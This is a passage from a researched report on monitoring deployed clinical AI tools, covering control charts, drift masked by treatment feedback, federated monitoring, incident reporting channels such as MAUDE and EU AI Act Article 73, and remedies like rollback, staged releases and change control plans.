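The CUSUM is a reasonable compromise for the separate charts, since it would produce only about one false alarm a year across all 60 hospitals. A regulator also needs the pooled chart, because the CUSUMs at single hospitals would take months to detect a fault that the pooled chart would detect within days.

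The second row depends on the inventory of connected equipment, which lets the regulator pool data from hospitals that share a scanner, a software version or a foundation model. The pattern of alarms can also suggest the cause. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a fall in performance cannot by itself identify the type of drift. But if sensitivity drops at every site on the day of an update, the update is probably the cause.

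In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to compare pooled and separate monitoring. They took a model that predicts from MRI scans whether a breast cancer will disappear with chemotherapy, treated its four data sources as separate hospitals, and added artificial drift at random. A program then compared each new batch of the model's outputs with a reference batch.

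A single monitor for the pooled outputs caught 55% of the batches with drift and correctly passed 93% of those without it. Separate monitors, each with a reference from its own site, caught 86% and correctly passed 86%. When the separate monitors shared one reference, they caught 90% but correctly passed only 65%, presumably because ordinary differences between the sites looked like drift. Overdispersion causes the same problem in a funnel plot.

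The study is small, with only 11 and 14 patients in the reference data at two of its four sites, and the drift was artificial. But it found the same trade-off between missed drift and false alarms that the calculations for the 60 hospitals predict. Rafael-Palou and colleagues also calculate the share of sites in alarm at the same moment, which would help a regulator separate a shared fault from a local one.

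### How many alarms a regulator can handle

England's health regulators have watched for unusual death rates since 2007, and their experience gives an idea of what national surveillance involves. In the system that Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe, monitoring about 1,200 patient groups at each of 160 hospital trusts could produce around 200,000 CUSUM charts at once. If each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the regulator could face around 10,000 false alarms, too many to investigate.

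Preventing every false alarm would require limits so high that the charts would miss real problems. The designers instead tried to control the false discovery rate, which is the share of alarms that are false. They found that keeping it below 10% usually meant reacting only to results that had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring under normal conditions. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Of 85 alerts in its first year, the regulator pursued 42 with the trusts after checking for explanations such as recording errors.

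Imperial College London runs a similar system. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts from it between 2007 and 2016 and looked closely at 154 that the regulator had investigated. In 69% of these, the trusts' own reviews found care that could be improved, and in 25% the trusts thought failings might have affected patients. In another 14%, the only problem was how staff had coded diagnoses.

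These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret, because a careful review of patients' notes at any hospital would probably find something to improve. A better test would include a comparison group, as the regulator's 2006 inspections did. It chose some hospitals because their data looked worrying and others at random. In the first group, 26% of checks found that a trust had wrongly declared that it met a standard, compared with 13% in the random group. The data did help inspectors find problems, though most checks in the worrying group found none. A regulator of AI could test its alarms this way by auditing a few randomly chosen hospitals whose charts look normal.

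Imperial's alerts also arrived late, with a median of 15 weeks between a chart crossing its limit and the letter to the hospital. Getting the data faster would save as much time as using a better chart. In 15 weeks, one of the 60 hospitals would see another 58 collapsed lungs, and a tool with 80% sensitivity would miss about 12 of them.

A newer NHS England system for maternity units works much faster. It tracks stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies born at full term. The data refresh daily, and the system emails staff as soon as a unit's CUSUM crosses a limit. According to NHS England's *Annex 4*, the chart adds the number of deaths in each period and subtracts a reference value k. To detect a doubling in deaths, k is set at about 1.44 times the expected number.

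The limits are low enough that a unit with nothing wrong reaches the amber limit after 20 periods on average and the red limit after 100. Sixty such units would produce about three false amber signals in every period. NHS England can accept this because a signal only starts a safety check, which the unit's own leaders must complete within eight working days. Imperial's alerts go to a trust's chief executive and can lead to an investigation lasting months, so a much higher limit makes sense there. AI monitoring could use both, with a low limit that prompts a hospital to review its recent misses and a high one that alerts the regulator.

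When nothing is wrong, the chart still gives an amber signal 5% of the time. The chance that a given signal is real also depends on how common real problems are, so NHS England is wrong to say that an amber signal means a 95% chance that the increase is real. Suppose that one of the 60 AI tools has drifted and the regulator tests each hospital once, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. It can expect about three false alarms and 0.8 true ones, so only about one alarm in five is real.

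NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) reports that, on past data, the system would have signalled at units that later had serious incidents. But results from units already known to have had incidents cannot show how often the system would have signalled at safe ones.

### When the AI changes the outcome it predicts

All these charts assume that the AI does not affect the outcomes used to judge it. This is roughly true of the X-ray tool, because a lung has already collapsed by the time the image is taken, but it is false for a tool that predicts an illness doctors can prevent. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, give the example of TREWS, a sepsis alert system that led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths. When an alert leads to treatment that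 prevents septic shock, the records show a patient who was flagged and never developed it, which looks like a false alarm.

Treating patients because a model flagged them can mimic drift and then hide it. In an invented example, a model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would become seriously ill without treatment. At first doctors ignore the model, and 30% of its flags prove right. Later they trust it and treat 800 of the 1,000, which halves those patients' risk. Only 180 patients now become ill, so the share of correct flags falls to 18% even though the model has not changed.

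Then the model does get worse, and only 200 of the next 1,000 flagged patients would become ill without treatment. Doctors notice and stop acting on its flags. All 200 become ill, so the chart shows an improvement from 18% to 20% even though the model has become worse.

One remedy is to chart only the patients who did not get the treatment, since the AI's advice did not alter their outcomes. Their overall results are still misleading, because doctors treat the patients with the highest scores, so the untreated patients are mostly low-risk. Feng and colleagues therefore compare patients with similar scores, for instance by charting how many untreated patients with a predicted risk of about 20% become ill.

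They show that this works under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same score and the same recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to how ill the patient would become. This is often doubtful, because a doctor can see that a patient looks unwell. The second condition allows doctors to act on such unrecorded signs, as long as the effect stays the same over time. For example, if doctors always pick out the sicker patients for treatment, perhaps only 12% of the untreated patients with a 20% score become ill. That rate is no cause for alarm unless it changes, for example by rising to 18%.

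In simulations, heavy reliance on the AI sometimes delayed the alarm. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, few high-risk patients were left to chart, so the chart was slow to detect a change that mainly affected that group. Heavy reliance caused no delay when the change affected low-risk patients just as much. The chance of detection fell by 30% when doctors changed how they chose patients at the moment the model failed. On real data, the chart raised an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic for a locked model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery.

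Another remedy represents all the patients by giving more weight to untreated patients of the kinds doctors usually treat. If one in five patients of a certain kind goes untreated, each untreated patient of that kind counts five times. The hospital first has to spend some time observing how doctors decide whom to treat. The method breaks down when doctors treat almost everyone the model flags, which is most likely when the model is accurate and doctors trust it. If only one in 100 goes untreated, that patient counts 100 times, and a single unusual outcome can distort the chart.

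The most direct solution is to assign some treatments at random. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* for a model that predicts whether a patient will have to return to hospital within 30 days, where the treatment is a follow-up appointment after five days. Randomly assigning such appointments seems defensible, but randomly withholding antibiotics from patients with suspected sepsis would not be.

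Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients who got the appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those who did not, because it left fewer patients without one. A chart that ignored the problem was erratic. It sometimes detected the change fastest, but only because the apparent accuracy had already dropped when doctors started using the model.

The best results came from a chart that searches for groups of patients in whom the model's predictions are too confident. It worked about as well without randomisation as with it, so a hospital could use it without changing anyone's care. It still relies on the first condition above, that doctors' decisions depend only on recorded information. It can also raise an alarm over a small group for whom the model was never accurate, so the hospital should check for such groups before it starts using the chart.

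### Monitoring without sharing patient records

Pooled charts need data from every hospital, but privacy rules and contracts often make it difficult to send patient records to a central body. In federated monitoring, each hospital analyses its own records and sends only summaries.

For the collapsed-lung tool, each hospital would need to send the regulator only the number of confirmed cases each month and the number the tool missed, such as 17 and 2. From these figures, the regulator can calculate the pooled sensitivity exactly, draw a funnel plot and update a CUSUM for each hospital. For these charts, full patient records would add only the order of cases within the month.

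*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, published in 2026, describes a trial of such a platform for commercial radiology AI at two NHS sites. The platform processed data locally and tracked the images going in, the AI's results, and how often staff agreed with them. It displayed both sites' figures centrally without exposing patient information. The trial took place in a simulated clinical setting, so it shows that hospitals can run this kind of system, but the system still needs to be tested to see whether it would catch real drift in time.

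Federated systems can also preserve differences that pooling the data would hide. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) studied complications from devices that remove blood clots from arteries in the brain. Some devices suck the clot out and others pull it out with a mesh tube, so their complications differ. A federated model that kept manufacturers separate predicted complications slightly better than one that pooled everything, scoring 3.19 against 2.93 (higher is better).

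That result came from a version without formal privacy protection. The researchers also tested a version that adds random noise to the summaries so that nobody can infer from them whether a particular event took place. Its score fell to −5.78, a loss many times larger than the gain from keeping manufacturers apart. It still did much better than a common alternative in which sites jointly train a model, but the researchers had not tuned that alternative and do not claim to have beaten a well-tuned version.

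A summary can hide a failure in a small group of cases. Suppose a hospital sees 200 collapsed lungs a year, 30 of them on images from a new portable X-ray machine. The tool catches only 60% of those 30 but 90% of the rest, so the hospital's overall sensitivity is 85.5%, about two standard errors below normal after a full year. The regulator cannot split that total afterward, so the hospital has to count each machine's cases separately from the start.

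The regulator also cannot see how a hospital arrived at its numbers. One hospital may confirm collapsed lungs with CT scans, while another relies on radiologists' reports, which make its tool look better. All the hospitals therefore need the same written definition of a confirmed case, and the regulator needs a way to check a sample of records on site.

Finer counts make privacy harder to protect. If a hospital reports one collapsed lung in a child in a given month, local people may be able to guess who it was. Adding random noise to the counts prevents this, but it distorts the smallest counts most. If each hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to its monthly count of misses, a single hospital's chart becomes almost useless, because its expected count is only 1.7. Across all 60 hospitals, the expected total is 100 misses, and the noise raises its standard deviation from about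 9 to 18. The faulty update, which doubles the total to 200, would still stand out clearly.

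## Collecting and reading incident reports

Incident reports can expose a fault at a hospital with too few patients to provide the regular supply of confirmed cases that a control chart needs. A report requires only one person to notice an error and tell somebody. For a report to expose the fault, though, the regulator has to receive the facts that explain it along with the complaint.

### One report from start to finish

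Suppose the X-ray tool at one of the 60 hospitals fails to flag a man's collapsed lung. The radiologist reads the flagged images first, so gets to the man's X-ray four hours late. An emergency doctor treats him and wonders why nobody called. The hospital had installed a new version of the tool three days earlier.

A doctor who knows what happened to a patient may not know that software had read the image. ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, surveyed 124 people in 2026, most of them in charge of quality, safety or risk. About 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and another 35% weren't sure whether they had. Doctors may also keep quiet for fear of blame. In 24x7's *AI in diagnosis, rural care gaps, preventable diseases*, ECRI's chief medical officer, Dheerendra Kommala, warns that staff can overlook early signs of risk when they do not feel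 safe raising concerns.

If the doctor reports the case, the hospital's safety team should add to the report the tool's version, its threshold and which X-ray machine took the image. The maker then compares the image with the software's log and decides whether the law requires it to tell the regulator.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that illustrates the maker's part. In January 2019, a hospital patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow Analysis, which simulates blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. The event was reported to the FDA as an injury. HeartFlow's investigation then found that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software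 had worked properly.

Babic and colleagues consider the "injury" label inaccurate because the device did not cause the harm. That seems too strict, since FDA rules list user error among the possible factors in a reportable event, and the patient received a wrong result either way. But a regulator who read only the label might look for a software fault.

Makers also sometimes lack information about an incident. In one report on a blood glucose monitor, the company wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

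| Fact | Who has it first | Why the regulator needs it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Treating doctor | To judge how urgent the problem is | The doctor doesn't know that AI was involved |
| Version | Hospital inventory | To link the error to an update | A later update overwrites the entry |
| Site | Hospital | To tell a local fault from a shared one | Somebody leaves the field blank |
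| Threshold | Whoever set up the tool | To tell a bad setting from bad software | The hospital never recorded it |
| Scanner and its software | Radiology department | To find other hospitals with the same machine | The report describes only the AI |

The regulator has to link this report with others. Suppose that staff report 2% of the tool's misses. The 60 hospitals have 1,200 misses a year, so the regulator gets about 24 reports a year, or one every two weeks. Even with a sound tool, chance would produce a week with three reports in nearly half of all years, so such a week is not alarming by itself. But if all three reports are about the new version, and hospitals still running the old one have sent none, the regulator has a lead and can ask the maker for the pooled miss rate.

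### The main channels

| Channel | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Makers, importers and hospitals by law; others voluntarily | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred | For makers, usually 30 days, or 5 if the public needs urgent protection |
| UK Yellow Card scheme | Health staff and the public | Suspected problems with medicines and devices | None for voluntary reports |
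| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | Health staff and organisations, voluntarily | Errors, malfunctions and near misses | None |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk AI | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The FDA publishes its reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), each entry contains the device, the maker, the type of event, dates and a written account. The system was created when devices were mostly hardware, such as stents and hip implants. Makers of some devices may send grouped summaries of malfunctions instead of separate reports, which saves work but may leave out the details that would connect an error to an update.

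The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme covers software that counts as a medical device. Researchers have studied UK reports about AI much less than American ones. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan to review such reports systematically. The team included staff from the MHRA and Kheiron, the maker of the Mia mammography tool.

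ECRI has accepted confidential reports about medical technology, free of charge, since 1972. In August 2026, it added an explicit route for reporting suspected AI errors, including errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they send a hazard report to makers, healthcare providers and regulators.

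This route is especially useful for tools that fall outside device law. Respondents to ECRI's survey encountered ambient scribes, which listen to consultations and draft notes, more often than any other AI tool. A scribe's maker may have no legal duty to report a wrong summary, but a nurse can still report it to ECRI. However, ECRI depends on voluntary reports and cannot order a recall.

Article 73 is the newest of the four channels. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it partly as an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which counts the reporting deadlines from the day the maker or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. A maker may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The national authority must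 act within seven days of receiving a report and must notify the Commission immediately.

The maker must also investigate. If the investigation involves altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, the maker must tell the authorities first. A maker that wants to replace a faulty version quickly should therefore keep an exact copy of the old one.

The start date for incident reporting is less clear. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, September 2025) gave August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, July 2026) then postponed the main rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

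Article 73 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk were postponed, so makers probably have little to report under it yet. A system already on the market when the postponed rules start will be exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

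Even after 2028, Article 73 will cover only a small part of what goes wrong with AI in hospitals. For medical devices, it covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination, because device law has its own rules for reporting deaths and injuries. A single doctor is unlikely to notice discrimination by an X-ray tool, because detecting it requires comparing results for many patients.

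### Warnings between countries

A product sold in several countries may produce only one report in each, so no national regulator would see a pattern. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum publishes shared codes for device problems, so that terms such as "software" or "output" mean the same thing in every country that uses them.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used these codes to combine American reports with European ones. Their software collected field safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective action, from regulators' websites in 18 countries. It found 909 notices that matched AI devices on the FDA's list. After the team removed irrelevant notices and duplicates, 179 remained, covering 39 devices.

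The method would let a regulator learn of a correction abroad without waiting for a colleague to call. But a maker issues such a notice only after deciding to act, so the method can spread only known warnings. EUDAMED's incident module should eventually collect European reports in one place, although it is not yet mandatory. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the EU also wants its reports to fit the common reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which would make them easier to compare with other countries' reports.

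### What the databases contain

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports in MAUDE to a set of 823 AI devices for the years 2010 to 2023. By comparison, the FDA has received 8,617 reports about one type of device for removing blood clots, according to *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events*.

Most of the 943 reports concern very few products. A system that identifies bacteria and other microbes is the subject of 319, and the Dario blood glucose monitor of 275. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table does not support the 98% figure, because its four largest product categories total only 776 reports, or 82%. Even so, the reports are so concentrated that the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices.

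Ren and colleagues also found that 826 of the 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024 had neither a report in MAUDE nor a European safety notice. Makers had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those appeared in neither source. Either somebody discovered the faults in those 22 devices another way, or the search, which relied on the names of makers and devices, missed some records.

Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by a British consultancy, lists 244 stand-alone AI devices in ten product categories with no reports or recalls. They include 83 products that alert staff to urgent scans, like the hypothetical collapsed-lung tool. The count of zero reports may not be exact, since Babic and colleagues list two in that category. Hardian Health considers three explanations: nobody uses these products, they never fail, or nobody reports their failures.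 It reasonably favours the last, because radiologists do use such tools and readily describe the tools' mistakes.

The reports that do exist often lack the facts a regulator would need to recognise drift.

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Without a date, nobody can tell whether an error followed an update. The FDA may hold more information than researchers can see. *MADE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for device reports, notes that the agency partly anonymises the reports before publishing them.

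The report categories also give little information about what went wrong. About 91% of the AI reports are labeled "malfunction", which covers anything from a wrong reading to an alert that never arrived. Two are labeled "death", both for the Dario monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. MAUDE has no category for drift, so a researcher could find it only by reading the written accounts, and even those describe one event at a time.

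### Why a slow decline seldom produces a report

After the faulty update, each hospital has 40 misses a year instead of 20, and no doctor can tell which ones the update caused. Every miss looks like the kind of error the maker warned about, so a radiologist who finds one has little reason to think the tool has changed. Incident reporting works better for automated vehicles because everyone involved in a crash knows it has happened.

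Babic and colleagues describe the same problem for tools that predict risk. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Errors in the device's estimates can be detected only across many such patients, so no individual case would prompt a report.

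Staff may also stop using a bad tool without telling anyone. Doctors who find a triage product unhelpful can ignore it, and the maker may never hear that it failed.

Hardian Health argues that a missed cancer should count as a reportable event, since the patient could die. If hospitals applied this rule to every miss, the hypothetical tool would generate 1,200 reports a year even while performing as validated, which is more than Babic and colleagues found for all AI devices over 14 years. The regulator would learn a great deal if every hospital complied, but the hospitals would in effect be running the audit of misses described earlier and filing a separate form for each patient.

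A better approach is to report audit results, which Hardian Health also suggests for hospitals that cannot report every error. Babic and colleagues propose that makers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in training data or conditions of use. This would help with changes the maker knows about, but a hospital that replaces its scanner may not tell the maker. EU device law already requires makers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. This rule directly addresses slow decline, but it works only if somebody counts the incidents.

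### Why counts are not rates

The number of reports a regulator receives depends on three things:

reports = cases × share of cases with an error × share of errors that people report

A database of reports contains only the result of this multiplication. In the invented example, very different situations can produce the same number:

| Situation | Collapsed lungs a year | Missed by the tool | Misses reported | Reports a year |
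|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool works as validated | 12,000 | 10% | 2% | 24 |
| Faulty update | 12,000 | 20% | 2% | 48 |
| Twice as many hospitals buy the tool | 24,000 | 10% | 2% | 48 |
| A safety campaign doubles reporting | 12,000 | 10% | 4% | 48 |
| Faulty update, and staff tire of reporting | 12,000 | 20% | 1% | 24 |

The last row is the most worrying, because the tool has got worse but the number of reports has not changed. Even if reporting habits stay constant, the change is hard to see at first, because the faulty update raises the expected number of reports from two a month to four, and a sound tool produces four or more in about one month out of seven.

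The real databases have the same weakness. Many of the Dario reports describe user mistakes, such as testing with an expired cartridge of strips, and Babic and colleagues point out that the company may just be diligent about reporting. Hardian Health found that the maker of RayStation, which plans radiotherapy, had reported small issues over 90 times and resolved them all without a recall. A regulator that ranked products by number of reports would penalise the companies that look hardest for faults.

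Researchers who used the clot-removal reports faced the same limits. They didn't know how many procedures had been done, and some manufacturers report more readily than others, so they compared the relative frequency of complications and did not estimate a patient's risk.

### Missing evidence in the public record

The most comprehensive study of reporting across sectors is *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026). It covers 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn largely from news coverage. The researchers checked each incident against nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US framework for managing AI risk. They used a program to search the accounts for words that suggested monitoring, reporting or correction.

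Among the incidents serious enough to fall under Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of a formal report. Only 9.4% of all the incidents showed signs of continuous monitoring, and the organisations' own monitoring detected just 24 of the 480, but 57.5% involved a recall, suspension or other withdrawal of the system.

These figures describe the public record, which may differ from what organisations did. A company can notify a regulator privately, and a journalist writing about the harm may never learn of the notification or may leave it out. A withdrawal is much more visible than a notification, which could explain part of the difference between the two rates. The database also leaves out most problems that companies found and fixed before anyone outside noticed. Article 73 did not yet apply when these incidents happened, so not reporting under it was not a breach.

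Mumtaz and colleagues report that 87.5% of the incidents detected internally at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of other incidents. They warn that well-run organisations may be better at both detection and compliance. A more basic problem is that the program used how an incident was discovered as one of its signs of monitoring, so an incident caught by a company's own monitoring was likely to count as monitored whatever else the company did. The study gives good reason to demand better records, but it cannot show how much internal monitoring improves compliance.

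### What reports catch that charts miss

A chart can detect only the failures somebody decided to measure. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients' vital signs remotely, has only two reports in Babic and colleagues' data. According to both, the platform failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither case led to severe harm, but the same fault could kill a patient.

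The collapsed-lung audit would miss a fault like this, because it records a success whenever the tool flags an image correctly, even if the flag never reaches the radiologist's screen. A single report from a doctor asking why nobody called could expose the problem.

Reports also describe how people use a tool. Ren and colleagues studied 43 recalled devices, and the most frequently reported problem, affecting 12 of them, was use that the maker had not expected. Sending the child's head scan to an adult-only tool was this kind of use. A hospital may have no accuracy figures for AI-drafted notes and summaries, so staff complaints may be the only early evidence of problems.

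Reporting should therefore take as little effort as possible. Hardian Health proposes a button inside the software that lets staff report a problem with one click. The button could automatically attach the version, threshold, scanner and time, so the doctor would only have to write a sentence about what happened. This would preserve most of the facts that now go missing, although the hospital would still need to add the patient's outcome later.

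If reporting becomes that easy, regulators will need help reading the reports. *MADE* tests language models that sort device reports by type of problem, which could help regulators find urgent ones sooner. However, nobody has extensively checked the labels in its data, and some of the labels came from device makers with an interest in the outcome. *MADE* also warns that models may overlook rare but severe events and reports written in unusual ways. Charts can't replace those reports, so a person should read every report that describes serious harm or that the software cannot confidently classify.

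## Correcting a system at one site or at all of them

An alarm shows that a tool may be faulty, but not how to correct it. Corrections can take minutes or months. A correction made in the wrong place can do more harm than the fault, for instance if a maker changes 59 working copies to repair one.

### From alarm to remedy

After an alarm, the people responsible have five things to do:

1. Confirm it. They check the counts and dates, and whether anyone has changed the definition of a confirmed case.
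2. Contain the harm while the investigation continues.
3. Find the cause.
4. Choose a remedy that fits the cause.
5. Check the result, record a new baseline and restart the charts.

Containment starts before anyone knows the cause, so its strength has to depend on what people can already observe. Rotalinti and colleagues base it on the speed and size of the drift. After a large change that appears within days or weeks in a diagnostic or triage tool, they would consider suspending the tool, investigating urgently and notifying the authorities. For a small change that develops slowly in a screening tool, sometimes over five to ten years, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough.

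To find the cause, they suggest asking first whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether the labels or definitions have. A hospital might do better to start with the definitions, because checking them may take only a phone call and could show that the alarm was false.

Suspending a faulty tool can do more harm than leaving it on. After the faulty update in the 60-hospital example, the tool at each hospital still flags 160 of the 200 collapsed lungs seen there in a year. If a hospital switches the tool off, its radiologists get no early warning of any of the 200. Suspension helps when staff treat unflagged images as normal, when false alarms delay urgent cases, or when the fault may be getting worse.

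### Comparing the remedies

The times below are rough estimates for software like the invented X-ray tool.

| Remedy | Time needed | Evidence needed first | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a local threshold | Days to weeks | Recent local scores, with some confirmed cases | Trades missed cases against false alarms |
| Recalibrate the scores | Weeks to months | Confirmed outcomes across the whole range of scores | Goes out of date as patients change |
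| Retrain the model | Months | Many labelled cases and a full new test | Can change results for any patient, and may need new approval |
| Restrict use | Same day | Signs that one machine or patient group accounts for the fault | Excluded patients lose the tool's help |
| Roll back to the old version | Hours to days | Signs that the fault began with the update | Brings back old faults, including security holes |
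| Suspend the tool | Same day | Reasonable suspicion of serious harm | Staff lose the tool's help |
| Recall the product | Days to weeks | A finding that the product is unsafe or breaks the rules | Every site must act, including those with no problem |

Recalibrating the scores brings predicted risks back into line with actual rates but, like setting a new threshold, it normally doesn't change how patients are ranked. If the ranking has become poor, the maker has to retrain the model or limit its use.

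Restricting use is often overlooked. If the X-ray tool misses too many collapsed lungs on images from one portable machine, the hospital can exclude that machine the same day and keep using the tool on images from the others. Rolling back to the old version is nearly as fast, but only if the maker has kept that version and it still works with the hospital's current equipment.

### One site or every site

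A sensible rule is to correct a problem where its cause lies, which may not be where it was detected. If the cause is a hospital's own scanner, patients or settings, that hospital should change something it can easily reverse, such as a threshold. If several hospitals share the cause, the maker should correct the system at all of them, including those whose charts still look normal. Hospitals should not retrain their own copies, and nobody should alter the model until the cause is known.

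Suppose one of the 60 hospitals installs new image-processing software on its X-ray machines on a Monday, and the tool begins to flag three times as many images. By Friday it has flagged 48, above the weekly limit of 45, and the named person suspends the tool. The other 59 hospitals' figures are normal. The inventory shows the date of the upgrade and lists 11 other hospitals with the same machines, so the maker asks them to postpone the upgrade.

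The hospital then runs the tool for two weeks on about 770 images without showing clinicians the results. That is enough to find a threshold that brings the flag rate to within about 1.7 percentage points of normal. But only seven or eight of those images will show a collapsed lung, and the new threshold might have restored the flag rate by missing more of them. If the machines have kept their raw data, the department can reprocess old images of confirmed cases with the new software and test the tool on them. If no threshold catches enough of these cases, as happened with the Philips mammograms in Switzerland, the hospital should stop using the tool on these machines.

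The second alarm comes after the faulty update, when the combined share of missed cases crosses its limit. The rise begins on the day of the update. Each hospital could lower its own threshold until the tool caught 90% of cases again, but it would have only about 17 cases a month on which to base the new threshold, and it would get more false alarms.

The maker should instead restore the old version everywhere. The hospitals together see about 33 collapsed lungs a day, so once they have confirmed a few days' cases, the combined chart will show whether the rollback worked. The maker can then look for the fault without patients' safety depending on how quickly it succeeds.

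### Releasing updates in stages

Before releasing an update, the maker should run the old and new versions on the same stored images. If the images included 500 confirmed collapsed lungs, the faulty update would miss about 100 and the old version about 50, a difference the maker could see within a day. The test would miss some faults, such as a new version that reads the images perfectly but fails to send its flags to the radiologist's screen.

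A staged release limits the damage from faults that only live use can reveal. Suppose the maker sends the faulty update to six hospitals first. Detecting the doubled miss rate takes about 69 confirmed cases however many hospitals have the update, and in about seven of those cases the update will miss a collapsed lung that the old version would have caught. Staging reduces further harm while hospitals confirm the cases. If confirmation takes two weeks, 60 hospitals will see another 460 collapsed lungs in that time, and the update will cause about 46 extra misses, compared with about five extra misses among 46 collapsed lungs at six hospitals.

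Testing the update at six hospitals first is slower, because they need three weeks to see 69 cases, while all 60 need two days. But the 54 hospitals still running the old version serve as a comparison group. If misses rise there too, the update is probably not the cause. The first six should differ from one another in their scanners and patients, or the test may miss a fault that affects only one kind of machine.

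Staged release is a poor way to deliver an urgent repair. If the version in use is missing 20% of cases and 54 hospitals wait five weeks for its replacement, it will miss about 100 extra cases there. A maker should therefore undo a bad update everywhere at once and release its replacement gradually.

### Changes agreed in advance

Some corrections need a regulator's permission, and a tool may go on making errors while its maker waits. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is meant to shorten that wait. The maker and the regulator agree in advance on certain changes, which the maker can then make without a new approval.

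*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) in August 2026, divides a plan into three parts. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Part | What it contains | Example for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of changes | Each change, the reason for it, its limits, and whether it applies everywhere or only at some sites | A separate threshold for each version of the scanner software, within a stated range |
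| Change plan | Test data and methods, pass marks, what happens after a failed test, and how the maker installs the change and informs users | The tool must catch at least 87% of 400 stored collapsed lungs and wrongly flag at most 7% of 2,000 other images |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | A higher threshold may miss small collapsed lungs |

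With this pass mark, a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass the sensitivity test about 98% of the time, and one whose sensitivity had fallen to 80% would almost never pass. IMDRF expects makers to abandon any change that fails its test. They should also test features that the change was not supposed to affect.

The forum also asks makers to consider how changes at single sites interact with changes made at every site. This matters because a general update that shifts the tool's scores could make 60 carefully chosen local thresholds wrong at once. The forum notes that some countries may not allow single-site changes.

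A plan cannot change what the device is for, so the maker of an adult X-ray tool could not use one to start offering the tool for children. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), changes outside the plan need a new submission in the US, as do most changes to the plan itself. But the insurer Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes draft FDA guidance that would let a plan for a moderate-risk device add another device it works with. Medmarc considers the FDA's rules for AI largely similar, so a maker might be able to add a new scanner this way.

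The US has gone furthest in putting these plans into practice. A 2022 law explicitly authorised the FDA to accept them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Under the FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. Makers may propose automatic or manual changes, either for the whole market or for single sites.

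The UK's MHRA supports such plans. *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023) lists five guiding principles for them that the MHRA agreed with its American and Canadian counterparts. But British device law does not yet formally provide for such plans.

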